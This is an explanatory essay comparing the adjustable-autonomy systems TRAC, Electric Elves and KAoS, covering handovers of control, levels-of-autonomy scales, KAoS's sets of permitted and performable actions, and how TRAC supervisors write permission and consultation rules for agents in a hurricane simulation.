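# Levels of autonomy and the transfer of control between people and software agents: TRAC, Electric Elves and KAoS compared

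## What adjustable autonomy is, and the three systems compared

Adjustable autonomy means changing what a running software agent may do or decide without a person. A software agent is a program that pursues tasks on someone's behalf, often for days or months at a time, and it faces decisions that its user might have wanted to make. Around 2000, most agents either did everything themselves or needed a person at every step. Several research groups were looking for something in between, and a small example from one of their offices shows why that is hard.

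*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) gives one plan that a software assistant could follow when its user has not turned up for a meeting. The assistant has the power to postpone the meeting for everybody. Five minutes before the start, it asks the user what to do. If he has not arrived by the start time, it waits. If he is still missing five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

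The user knows whether he is coming. The assistant can only guess, from his calendar, the GPS receiver on his handheld computer and signs of activity on his office machine, so it makes sense to ask him. But he may have no signal, and an assistant that does nothing until it hears from him leaves his colleagues sitting in a room. An early version of the system had exactly this fault and could wait indefinitely. In the plan above, the decision goes to the user and comes back to the assistant ten minutes later. Each such passing of one particular decision, from agent to person or from person to agent, is a handover. (The literature also says "transfer of control".)

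### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, or self-direction, which is freedom from outside control, or how much an agent may decide for itself. An agent can have one without the other. A bank clerk who can judge a large loan well but must send it to a manager for approval is self-sufficient but not self-directed. A meeting assistant that is allowed to postpone any meeting, but has no information about where its user is, has self-direction without self-sufficiency.

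Adjustable autonomy concerns an agent's self-direction. Self-sufficiency is a reason for changing it, and the early systems differ in how much weight they give that reason. In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) assume that agents already have plans for every task, and they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent may make decisions on its own initiative. A person steps in because her judgement is better or the stakes are high. In the meeting case, the assistant gives up some self-direction because it is not self-sufficient: it lacks a fact that only the user has. The distinction persists in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a recent essay from the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability.

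Definitions of adjustable autonomy differ mostly over who does the adjusting. In *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001), a human supervisor varies the degree to which agents decide without human intervention. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002), entities are described as "dynamically varying their own autonomy", typically by passing control to a human user. Adopting either definition settles in advance who makes the adjustment, which is one of the main questions about these systems. The wider definition at the start of this section, a change in autonomy at run time whoever makes it, leaves that question open.

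### The three systems

Karen Myers and David Morley built TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities) at SRI International, a research institute. Their test system simulates a major hurricane in Central America. Trucks and helicopters, each with its own controlling agent, survey roads and bridges, find out what food, water and medicine the towns need, and help with emergencies. Too much is happening for one commander to steer every vehicle, but Myers and Morley think the operation still needs human supervision. TRAC leaves the agents free to act but lets the supervisor write rules, during the operation, about which actions need her approval and which choices she wants to make herself.

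Researchers at the University of Southern California built Electric Elves and tried it on themselves. It ran around the clock at the university's Information Sciences Institute starting June 1, 2000. It had about 15 agents, including nine personal assistants, each serving one person and named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The agents rescheduled meetings, held auctions to find a presenter for the weekly research meeting, tracked visitors' flights and faxed lunch orders to restaurants. In this system, the agent itself compares the harm of waiting for its user with the harm of a mistake, and plans a sequence of transfers of control ahead of time.

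Unlike the other two systems, KAoS is a set of services for governing other people's agents. Jeffrey Bradshaw and his colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida developed it and used it in military and space applications. Its central concept is the policy, an explicit rule on an agent's behaviour that people can change without modifying the agent's code or needing its cooperation. The group also added Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy), a component that can itself adjust policies within bounds that people have set.

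The three systems therefore had different jobs. TRAC's prototype directed simulated vehicles, Electric Elves ran the diaries of nine researchers, and KAoS was infrastructure on which others could build agents. When two of them differ, the difference may come from the task more than from any view about people and machines. For example, an office assistant has to plan for a user who is away from his phone, while a commander whose only job that day is supervision is easier to reach.

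### Where the comparison comes from

The first comparison covered only two of the systems. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003), a position paper for a workshop on computational autonomy, compared "user-based" autonomy, represented by TRAC, with "agent-based" autonomy, represented by Electric Elves. Its four authors, Rajiv Maheswaran, Milind Tambe, Pradeep Varakantham and Karen Myers, included a builder of each system. Myers and Tambe later co-wrote *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (Myers, Berry and colleagues, 2007), which described a single office assistant from CALO, a large project to build a learning assistant.

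In 2004 Bradshaw and his colleagues took over the pair, put their own system beside it and compared all three on seven questions:

1. Who starts the change? It may be a person, the agent itself or some third party.
2. Why? This is the reason for the adjustment, such as a gap in the agent's knowledge or a user's wish for closer control.
3. What changes? An adjustment might alter which actions the agent may take, for instance, or who makes a certain decision.
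4. What holds by default? An action that no policy mentions is either allowed (a permissive default mode) or forbidden (a restrictive one).
5. How long does the change last? It may cover one decision, a limited period, or all the time until someone reverses it.
6. Who has the last word? This party, the final arbiter, is the one whose decision stands when person and agent disagree.
7. Who enforces the limits? The locus of enforcement is the component that makes a policy effective, and it may be the agent itself or something outside it.

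The KAoS group wrote the three-way comparison, chose the questions and supplied one of the three sets of answers. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but the group knew its own system firsthand and the other two mainly from publications, which is a good reason to check its account of TRAC and Electric Elves against papers by the people who built them.

The seven questions suit a group that builds policy systems, because most of them concern the form of a rule: its default, its duration and what enforces it. None of them covers whether the system picks the right moment to involve a person, although Scerri and colleagues call whether and when to transfer control "arguably the fundamental research problem in adjustable autonomy". An assistant that interrupted its user at the worst possible times could get the same seven answers as one that interrupted him only when it should. The sixth question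 also fits the meeting case poorly, because it supposes that person and agent disagree, whereas the missing user hasn't answered at all.

### Rule changes and handovers

The question of who starts a change has at least two answers for each system, because "change" covers two kinds of event. A handover passes one particular decision from one party to another and ends once somebody has made that decision. A rule change alters the standing rules that determine when handovers occur or which actions the agent may take, and it affects every later case that the changed rule covers.

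In the meeting example, the assistant starts both handovers. It gives the user control by asking him what to do, and takes control back when it stops waiting and acts. Suppose the user then finds that it has postponed the one meeting of the week that must never move, and tells it not to do so again. Electric Elves allows this. After some experience with real users, its builders added what Scerri and colleagues call safety constraints, which let a user forbid or require an action regardless of what the agent's own calculation favours. Adding such a constraint is a rule change that the user starts, so the agent and the user can each take the initiative in the same system.

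If we imagine the meeting under TRAC (its builders never made a meeting assistant), the user and the agent each start the same kind of change as in Electric Elves. The user starts a rule change by writing a rule that the agent must get his permission before postponing a meeting. The next morning, the agent is about to postpone one, finds that the rule applies, and starts a handover by asking him.

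TRAC and Electric Elves still differ in why the agent asks a person. A TRAC agent asks because the situation matches a rule that a person wrote, while an Electric Elves agent asks because its own estimate of the benefits and drawbacks favours asking. The labels "user-based" and "agent-based" are unclear about this difference, since the first describes how TRAC's rules are changed and the second describes how Electric Elves hands over control. Myers and Morley write that control over autonomy in their model "rests solely with the human supervisor", which is true of the rules, but the agent makes the request for permission, at a moment the supervisor did not pick.

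It seems more useful to ask who initiated each event separately than to trace the initiative back to earlier instructions. A TRAC agent does carry out an instruction its supervisor gave earlier, so there is some reason to credit the supervisor with the initiative. But the assistant in Electric Elves also works from something people supplied earlier, its builders' model of how harmful delays, interruptions and mistakes are. By the same reasoning, the programmers would be the initiators in Electric Elves, and no agent would ever initiate anything.

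KAoS differs from the other two mainly in who can change the rules. Only the supervisor can change them in TRAC, whereas in KAoS a person or Kaa can. Kaa is neither the user nor the agent whose autonomy is being adjusted.

### Mixed initiative

The related term "mixed-initiative interaction" causes some confusion here. It roughly means that a person and a machine both contribute to a task and either may take the lead. Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, but they found that it still had no agreed definition.

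Computer scientist Robin Cohen proposed one of the better-known definitions, which separates mixed initiative from adjustable autonomy. According to the KAoS paper, she considered a system mixed-initiative if the agent wholly determines how it interacts with people. If something outside the agent imposes how it interacts, the system has adjustable autonomy. She also thought mixed-initiative systems generally consist of one user and one agent.

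The KAoS researchers reject this distinction because an agent can fit both descriptions. They argue that a good agent would decide for itself when to approach a person and would also obey any outside policies about doing so. They also see no reason to limit mixed initiative to one person and one agent. They prefer to call a system mixed-initiative if it can adjust its engagement with people to suit the situation, wherever the adjustment comes from.

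The meeting example supports their view. By Cohen's test, Electric Elves is a mixed-initiative system when the assistant decides by its own calculation to ask its user. Once the user forbids it to move the weekly meeting, an outside rule governs part of its behaviour, and the same system has adjustable autonomy. A classification that changes when a user adds one rule isn't much use. People who build these systems don't keep the two categories apart either. Myers and Morley, whose agents follow rules from outside, list mixed-initiative control among the things that a framework like theirs needs. Cohen's own usage is also inconsistent. *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems*, which she wrote with Cheng and Micacchi, describes agents that reason about adjusting their own autonomy and determine when, and to whom, control should pass. That sounds like mixed initiative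 by the test that the KAoS paper attributes to her.

Cohen's distinction still partly holds if one applies it to single adjustments instead of whole systems. There is a real difference between a request to the user that comes from the agent's reasoning, as in an Electric Elves handover, and one that comes from a rule someone imposed, as in TRAC. The KAoS group's broader definition drops this distinction and also makes "mixed-initiative" and "adjustable autonomy" mean nearly the same thing. In its own conference paper, *Kaa* (2005), the group complains of a general lack of consensus on the field's terms and basic concepts. Researchers still combine the two ideas. In a 2026 conference paper, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib plan mixed-initiative interaction and changes in an agent's level of autonomy within a single mathematical framework.

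## What is adjusted: one scale of levels or several separate limits

Since the late 1970s, engineers have used scales that treat autonomy as a single quantity, so a supervisor can only give an agent more freedom or less. The KAoS group instead treats autonomy as several limits on an agent that can be changed independently, which means the supervisor has to specify what the agent is free to do.

### Scales of levels

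The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of working the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. An operator could move such an arm himself, or press a button and let a computer unscrew a nut and put it in a box. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook by Sheridan, people at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or not, and the scale was meant to counter that view. Its ten levels go roughly like this:

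1. The person makes all the decisions and hands the computer a finished job to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action and informs the person in time for him to stop it.
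7. The computer does the whole job and has to tell the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if he asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that he should know.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

More than one thing changes as the levels in this list rise. The lower levels differ in who thinks of the options and who picks one. The person's silence stops the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards. An agent that waits for approval before every action and then never reports the result has no obvious place in the list.

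Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that the levels also leave out whether the machine is capable of the job. The levels specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in its behaviour. A robot that does the whole job and reports on request is at level 8 even if it does the job badly. The scale therefore measures self-direction and assumes self-sufficiency.

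Sheridan himself helped to split the scale up in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. This suits the meeting assistant in Electric Elves quite well. It tracks its user, estimates whether he will turn up and notifies the other participants, all without help. Only the choice of whether to delay the meeting moves back and forth between the assistant and the user, and a single overall level would hide that.

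Some experimental support for the split already existed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared different levels on a simulated control task. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. If it failed, they found it harder to recover because they had not been doing that part of the task. When the computer chose the action, their workload fell and performance improved only slightly. The effects depended on which part of the task the computer took over, which a single rank doesn't record.

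Four ratings may still be a poor guide to what happens in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, largely agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. This is a bigger problem for using levels to predict how well people will work with a machine than for describing how the machine was designed.

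Work on AI agents has returned to scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the role left for the user. They give one agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- As an operator, the user plans the research himself, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when he wants it to.
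- As a collaborator, he edits a plan that the agent has drafted, keeps some of the tasks for himself and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- As a consultant, he answers the agent's questions and comments on its work. He can pause the agent, but he may have no way to take over.
- As an approver, he mostly just accepts or refuses actions that need his consent.
- As an observer, he watches.

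Feng and his co-authors distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and which depends partly on an agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their scale deliberately covers only autonomy, and a developer can restrict agency separately.

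### Autonomy as sets of actions

The KAoS group does not use a scale. For each action, it asks whether the agent can, may and must do it. "Can" is descriptive, while "may" and "must" depend on policies. An authorization policy allows or forbids an action, and an obligation policy requires an action or waives the requirement.

One of the group's examples is a small flying robot that patrols the corridors of a space station and checks the air. Suppose that it has air sensors, a barcode reader and a radio, but no arms. The group's seven sets of actions then work as follows:

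- Potential actions are all the actions, by anybody, in the vocabulary that the policy system uses to describe its domain. Inspecting a visiting supply ship is one of them. The vocabulary doesn't have to be complete, and can leave out actions that no policy will ever need to mention.
- Possible actions are the potential actions that some person or machine, or several together, could plausibly carry out in the present situation. If no supply ship has docked today, nobody can inspect one.
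- Performable actions are the possible actions that a particular agent is capable of. Closing a hatch is possible, because an astronaut could do it, but our robot can't. Some actions are performable only jointly. To test the air behind a wall panel, for instance, an astronaut has to remove the panel and the robot has to take the reading.
- Permitted actions are those that the authorizations allow. Suppose the robot may measure the air, close hatches and inspect supply ships, but may not scan barcodes.
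- Available actions are both possible and permitted.
- Achievable actions are the available ones that the agent can also perform. Like performable actions, they can be joint.
- Obligated actions are those that an obligation requires, such as measuring the air in the corridor every hour.

If ∩ stands for the overlap of two sets, then for a single agent:

available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

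Here is how four of the robot's actions come out:

| Action | Possible today | Robot can perform it | Robot may do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the corridor air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Achievable |
| Scan equipment barcodes | Yes | Yes | No | Performable but not available |
| Close a hatch | Yes | No | Yes | Available but not achievable |
| Inspect a supply ship | No | No | Yes | Permitted but not possible |

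The potential, possible and performable actions are nested, each set inside the one before. The permitted actions cut across this nesting, because an action can be permitted even if nobody can perform it. The scheme can therefore reveal mismatches between permission and ability. For example, the robot is able to take an inventory of the equipment but needs permission to do so. It already has permission to close a hatch, but needs an arm or an astronaut's help.

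The KAoS group thinks that no agent should be obliged to do something that it isn't permitted or able to do, or that the situation makes impossible. The robot couldn't obey an order to close the hatch every night, and an order to scan barcodes would contradict the ban on scanning them. A supervisor who knew only that the robot was "at level 7" would not notice either problem.

Permissions are easy to list because somebody wrote them down, but a list of the actions an agent can perform is an estimate. The estimate may be good for a robot with three instruments. The AI agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, however, has a web browser and can run code, and nobody could list everything it can do. For agents like that, the permitted and obligated sets seem more useful than the performable set.

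### Four types of adjustment

The KAoS group distinguishes four ways of adjusting an agent's autonomy, which differ in which of these limits they move.

Adjusting permissions changes what the agent may do. In the space station example, the crew could let the robot use its idle barcode reader to take inventory while it patrols. They could also take a permission away, for example if the robot kept relying on a faulty sensor.

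Adjusting obligations changes what the robot must do. The crew might require it to report its status more often, or to get an astronaut's approval before it enters a laboratory. If it had too much to do, they could drop the inventory or extend a deadline. A new obligation usually leaves an agent less free, even if its permissions stay the same, because meeting the obligation takes time and resources that the agent could have used for something else.

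What is possible for an agent depends on its surroundings. Suppose the robot is permitted to send video and has the equipment for it, but the nearest wireless access point is too slow. Changing the policy won't help, but somebody can install a faster access point, or the robot can move closer to an existing one. A program without a body may similarly be able to move to a computer with a better connection.

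Adjusting capabilities changes what the agent can do. An astronaut might repair the robot's sensor or fit a new one. The KAoS group also counts help from others, so an agent gains a joint capability when it gets access to a partner with an arm.

Calling all four of these changes adjustments of autonomy is a bit odd. A faster access point lets the robot make more use of the freedom it already has, but doesn't change what it may do or decide without a person. If such changes counted, replacing a flat battery would also be an adjustment of autonomy.

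The broad list is useful when an agent gets stuck. The component that tries to help it needs to compare remedies, and a new permission won't help an agent that lacks a sensor. Listing all four categories makes it harder to overlook the three besides permissions. But a description of what a person controls is clearer if it separates permissions and obligations from possibilities and capabilities.

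### Two agents that handle mail

Suppose two agents manage someone's email. Agent A may send messages without asking but needs approval to delete them, while Agent B may delete messages without asking but needs approval to send them. It is not obvious which agent is more autonomous.

If each agent reports any action it takes without asking first, then on Sheridan and Verplank's scale agent A is at level 7 for sending and level 5 for deleting, and agent B is at level 5 for sending and level 7 for deleting. Both average 6, but at level 6 a computer announces an action and leaves the person time to stop it, which neither agent ever does.

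The four functions don't separate the agents either. Sending a message and deleting one both involve choosing an action and carrying it out, so over the whole job A and B get the same four ratings. Under the five roles, their user is an approver in both cases. (One could rate each function for each kind of action, but the result would be a table of separate limits and no longer a scale.)

Agent A could send a client's confidential file to the wrong person, and agent B could destroy the only copy of it, so their user would hardly treat the two agents as equivalent.

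Agent A may only send without asking, and agent B may only delete without asking, so neither agent's set of permitted actions contains the other's. Agent C, which may do both without asking, has more freedom than either of them, and agent D, which must ask about both, has less. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs, such as A and B, have no ranking.

Giving each action a weight always makes it possible to rank the agents. If sending counts for three points and deleting for one, agent A ranks higher. But the weights presumably depend on how much harm each action could do, which varies from user to user. A lawyer who worries most about what gets sent and someone without backups who worries more about deletion could reasonably rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

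The same problem arises when autonomy is measured by capabilities instead of permissions. Goodrich and colleagues define a robot's behaviour potential as the set of all courses that events could take when it runs its program, from any starting state and within a time limit. The courses that reach the goal make up its success potential, and its fulfilment is the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential. A thermostat that always cools the room never needs help, so its fulfilment is one, the highest possible value. But its behaviour potential is tiny, so it ranks near the bottom by that measure. Both measures seem like fair readings of "autonomous".

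*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists as myths both that autonomy has one dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. The mail agents support the paper's view that autonomy has more than one dimension. Levels can still be meaningful, since agent C has more freedom than agent D on any sensible scale. But they don't work when agents differ in their exceptions, and most practical rules about agents are exceptions of some kind.

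### What levels are still good for

Sheridan argues that critics have asked too much of the scale. Some complained that it gave no guidance on using it to design a system, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the 1978 report was never intended to give any. A scale meant to show that there is something between manual and automatic doesn't have to rank every pair of agents.

Levels are also short, which matters to people who can't study every rule. A regulator who has to sort a thousand products, for example, would probably rather have a level for each than a list of permissions for each. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, includes a chart of levels of automation from high to low. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to developers so that other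 developers, and other agents, know how an agent behaves. They expect the certificates to help with assessing risk and building systems out of several agents.

Ordinary users have a similar reason to like levels. Few people want to go through many permissions before an assistant can open their mail. Choosing a level such as "ask me before anything consequential" is quicker, although somebody still has to decide which actions are consequential.

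The loss of detail is acceptable for sorting agents and choosing a first setting, but not for controlling them. Agents A and B would get the same certificate. A law firm that relied on it would know that some actions need approval, but not whether sending a client's file is one of them. The obvious compromise is to state a level and then list the exceptions. The list would then control what the agent may do, with the level as a summary for people who don't need the details.

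### What each of the three systems can adjust

None of the three systems adjusts autonomy on a single scale. In their comparison, the KAoS researchers describe three kinds of adjustment in TRAC and classify all of them as obligations. A permission requirement obliges an agent to get approval before a certain class of actions. Under a consultation requirement, the agent must pass a certain class of choices to the supervisor. A strategy preference specifies how the supervisor would like the agent to do the work.

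A permission requirement is classified as an obligation because it requires the agent to ask before acting but doesn't ban the action. It could equally be described as a ban that lasts until the supervisor approves. Both descriptions lead to the same behaviour as long as the agent follows its rules. If the agent acts without asking, the obligation doesn't block the action, whereas a ban gives another component a reason to stop it.

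Strategy preferences fit less well as a way to adjust autonomy. Myers and Morley present them alongside adjustable autonomy, as a separate way of directing agents, and a preference about which route a truck should take doesn't change how much the truck's agent decides without a person. The KAoS paper correctly counts three forms of guidance in TRAC, but by Myers and Morley's own account only two of them adjust autonomy.

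In Electric Elves, an assistant facing a decision has three choices. It can make the decision, hand it to a person, or change the arrangements with other people to gain time, usually by postponing the meeting. These choices are steps in a handover plan. Electric Elves also has safety constraints, and adding one is a rule change. This fits the KAoS types of adjustment easily, because a constraint that forbids an action removes a permission, and one that requires an action adds an obligation. Postponement is closest to an adjustment of possibilities, since a user who couldn't have answered by ten o'clock may well be able to answer by a quarter past.

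This part of the comparison therefore covers only rule changes in TRAC, but both handovers and rule changes in Electric Elves. TRAC's consultation requirements also make its agents hand over decisions, though a reader could conclude from this comparison that they never do.

KAoS's developers, who drew up the list of four types, say it covers all of them. KAoS can change permissions and obligations directly, since they consist of policies. It can change possibilities and capabilities only when something outside the policies can be changed, such as by switching to a faster connection or finding another agent with time to help. For example, if the space station has no spare arm, changing the policies won't enable the robot to close the hatch.

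## When a person starts the change: TRAC's rules for asking permission and advice

A supervisor who uses TRAC changes her agents' autonomy by writing rules while they work, and she can drop a rule when the situation changes. A rule can transfer a particular decision from an agent to her.

### The decisions an agent makes

TRAC's agents follow a common design in AI, the belief-desire-intention model. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, for example that a certain bridge is down. Its desires are the goals it has to achieve, and its intentions are the plans it has started to carry out. (All three are entries in a program's memory, whatever the words suggest.)

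The agent's plans come from a library that programmers write in advance. Every plan has a cue, which is the new goal or event it responds to, and preconditions, which must be true before the agent can use it. For example, TIGER, the hurricane simulation in which Myers and Morley tried out TRAC, has a plan for starting a new task immediately. Its cue is the arrival of a task, and its precondition is that the agent's vehicle is free. Plans also contain variables, such as the start and destination of a route, which the agent fills in when it uses the plan.

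The agent runs through the same loop over and over. It collects new goals and new information, looks for plans whose cues and preconditions fit, picks from among them, and carries out a few steps of everything it has under way. Myers and Morley find three kinds of decision in this loop:

1. whether to respond to a new goal or event
2. which plan to use when several fit
3. which values to give the plan's variables

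Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy by which of these three decisions it may make on its own initiative. An agent can therefore be free to choose its own routes but still have to ask before it drops a task.

Two plans can have the same cue and preconditions but work very differently, so the choice between them can matter. For example, one route planner might find the best route slowly, while another uses a rule of thumb to find a decent route quickly. A supervisor with an ambulance waiting would care which one the agent used.

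### Three kinds of guidance

Myers and Morley call the supervisor's rules "guidance". Under one of their permission requirements, an agent must get the supervisor's approval before it abandons a survey task with a priority above 3, on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent has already chosen an action when it asks, and the supervisor approves or rejects it.

A consultation requirement leaves the choice to her. She might want to decide how to respond whenever a survey fails, which is a choice between plans, or pick the location of every staging base, which is a choice of value for a variable. Consultation is more work for her than permission, because she has to come up with an answer rather than approve or reject one proposal. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that needs permission is at level 5, and an agent that must consult is somewhere near the bottom. The same truck can be at both levels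 for different decisions.

Agents follow a strategy preference without asking the supervisor anything. Here are two examples from *Directing Agent Communities*:

- Contact nongovernmental organizations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast.
- Use helicopters for surveys only in sectors that trucks will probably be unable to reach for more than a week.

Preferences can make handovers unnecessary. If the supervisor has refused the same request four times in one morning, she could write a preference against that action, and the agents would then rank it lower and propose it less often. However, she would no longer look at each case. Preferences can also contradict one another, while permission and consultation requirements cannot.

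### How a rule names a class of actions

TRAC has two kinds of label that let a supervisor refer to a whole class of plans, such as all those that abandon a task, however the programmers wrote them. During a hurricane, she can't write a separate rule for every plan in the library, and she may not know what the plans are.

A feature is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from others for the same job. In the route example, one planner has the features Optimal and Slow, and the other has Heuristic and Fast. A role is the part an object plays in a plan. If the plan's code has variables called location.1 and location.2, the roles Start and Destination show what each is for.

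Features and roles together make up an activity specification, which describes a class of actions. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, define it as a set of four things:

α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

F⁺ contains the features a plan must have, and F⁻ contains the features it must not have. R is a list of roles, and φ is a condition on whatever fills them. If F⁺ is {Survey}, F⁻ is {Heuristic}, R is {Start, Destination} and φ requires both places to be in the same sector, then α covers every survey plan that starts and ends in the same sector and doesn't rely on a rule of thumb.

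A rule also needs an agent context, which specifies when it applies. The context can refer to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, so a supervisor can limit a rule to agents that have certain information, are pursuing a certain goal or are already doing a certain task.

Myers and Morley translate one English rule in full: "Seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager." (The Ops Manager runs operations such as road repair.) It comes out like this:

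| Part of the rule | Content | English words it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent context: desire | Carry out a survey request from the operations manager, for any location and at any priority | "requested by the Ops Manager" |
| Constrained activity: feature | Abandon | "abandon" |
| Constrained activity: role | Current-Task | "tasks" |
| Constrained activity: condition on the role | The type of Current-Task is survey | "survey" |

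The context doesn't specify beliefs or intentions, so the rule applies whatever the agent believes or intends. Whenever the agent has the stated desire and is about to take an action that fits the activity, it must ask permission first.

Read literally, the translated rule wouldn't apply to a truck that leaves a survey to help at an emergency, which is probably the situation the supervisor was most worried about. Myers and Morley describe the desire in a context as the motivation for the action that needs permission, and the truck's reason for abandoning the survey is the emergency. Under the definitions in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, a rule's author can specify whether the desire has to be the goal the agent is currently choosing a plan for, either that goal or one of the larger goals behind it, or any goal the agent has. The last option makes the rule apply to the truck.

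A commander is unlikely to think about the scope of goals while roads are flooding, so someone has to design a form or menu that turns her English into the right formal rule. Myers and Morley excluded human-computer interaction from their project.

Consultation requirements have the same kind of context, followed by the role the supervisor wants to fill herself. "When in radio contact, consult when selecting locations for staging bases" becomes a belief (the agent is in radio contact) and a role (Staging-Base). An agent without radio contact doesn't match the context, so it picks the location itself instead of waiting for a supervisor it can't reach.

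This only works if whoever wrote the rule anticipated the problem. It also doesn't help when the radio works but the supervisor is busy with another crisis. *Directing Agent Communities* explains what an agent does after a refusal, but doesn't discuss what it does if the supervisor never replies.

### A truck, a survey and a medical emergency

In TIGER (short for TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response), a coordinator agent stands between the supervisor and the vehicles. Requests for information go into a pool, and the coordinator matches each one with a free truck or helicopter, considering its location and which roads are open. Each vehicle works on one task at a time. In an emergency, the coordinator bypasses the pool, chooses a vehicle and passes the event directly to its agent, which may already be busy.

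The agent can then combine several of six actions. It can ignore the event, register it as a task for later or adopt it now. It can abandon its current task, postpone it or transfer it back to the coordinator. Programmers tag each plan with the actions it involves, and these tags are the features that the supervisor's rules refer to.

This example combines these parts, using made-up numbers. A truck is surveying bridges, a task with priority 5, when the coordinator notifies its agent of a medical emergency in a nearby town, with 12 people hurt and a severity of 8 out of 10. Two of the supervisor's rules apply, both taken from Myers and Morley's examples. The first requires the agent to get permission before abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. The second is a strategy preference for responding to a medical emergency if it affects more than 10 people and its severity exceeds the priority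 of the current task.

The agent has four plans that fit the situation. The preference applies, since 12 is more than 10 and 8 is more than 5, so plans that adopt the emergency move to the top. Suppose the full ranking is:

1. Abandon the survey and go to the emergency.
2. Postpone the survey and go to the emergency.
3. Continue the survey and register the emergency as a task for later.
4. Continue the survey and ignore the emergency.

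The agent selects the plan to abandon the survey. Before carrying it out, the agent checks the plan against the permission requirements. The plan has the feature Abandon and the current task is a survey with priority above 3, so the agent has to ask the supervisor for permission, which the supervisor refuses.

The agent then moves to the next plan in its ranking, which is to postpone the survey. This plan doesn't have the feature Abandon, so no rule requires permission for it. The truck drives to the town, then returns to the bridges.

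The supervisor's refusal ruled out one plan without telling the agent what was wrong with it, so she may not have got what she wanted. If she was afraid that nobody would ever finish the survey, postponing it is a good outcome. But if a supply convoy was waiting for news of the next bridge, her refusal achieved nothing, because the truck left the bridge anyway and didn't need to ask her again.

She could have prevented this with a broader rule that also covered postponing and transferring a survey. But in the same emergency, the agent could then have to ask her in turn about each plan the rule covered before it reached one that kept the truck where it was. This seems to be a general problem with approving actions one at a time, since a narrow rule lets the agent reach much the same result through a similar action and a broad rule makes it ask many questions.

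If the supervisor refuses every plan the agent asks about, the agent continues down the list until it finds one that needs no permission or runs out of plans. In the simplified set of plans that Myers and Morley describe in 2002, the plan for ignoring a task has no real precondition, so it is always available. If a truck's supervisor refuses every other plan, the truck therefore ignores the emergency and leaves it to other vehicles, unless a rule requires permission for ignoring it too.

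### Why the supervisor gets the decision

A TRAC agent that asks for permission is able to continue, and would do so if no rule required it to ask. Myers and Morley want the supervisor involved because few plan libraries match a person's experience, breadth of knowledge and ability to reason. In the truck case, the supervisor might know that an ambulance is already on its way to the town. She may also have her own preferences, since two capable commanders could disagree about how much a survey is worth. Guidance lets the same agents work for either commander.

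*Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* recommends human direction especially for domains that are too complex for anyone to write down the right behaviour for every eventuality. This is in some tension with the framework's assumption that the plan library covers everything the agents' tasks require. Both can be true only if "covers" means that the agent always has some plan to use, though not necessarily a good one. TRAC's agents are therefore self-sufficient only in a rather weak sense.

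A system that relies on rules needs its supervisor to foresee where agents will choose poorly. If no rule mentions an action, a TRAC agent may take it, even when it is unsure or the stakes look unusually high. For example, if a truck finds that the only road to a town runs through a camp full of evacuees, it would drive through without asking unless someone had written a rule about camps. If a rule requires permission to abandon a survey, the truck would also ask before abandoning the survey of a bridge that collapsed an hour ago, although the answer is obvious.

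The supervisor can predict, at least roughly, when her agents will ask, because she wrote the conditions. If she gets too many requests about surveys, she can find the rule responsible and raise its threshold from 3 to 6. This would be harder with an agent that calculates for itself whether to ask, because she would have to work out which of its estimates to change.

### How well the label "user-based" fits

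Maheswaran and colleagues call TRAC user-based and Electric Elves agent-based. They define adjustable autonomy as the strategies by which an agent selects itself, a user or another agent to make a decision. By this definition, the agent selects in both approaches, so "user-based" can only mean that the agent selects by criteria that a user wrote.

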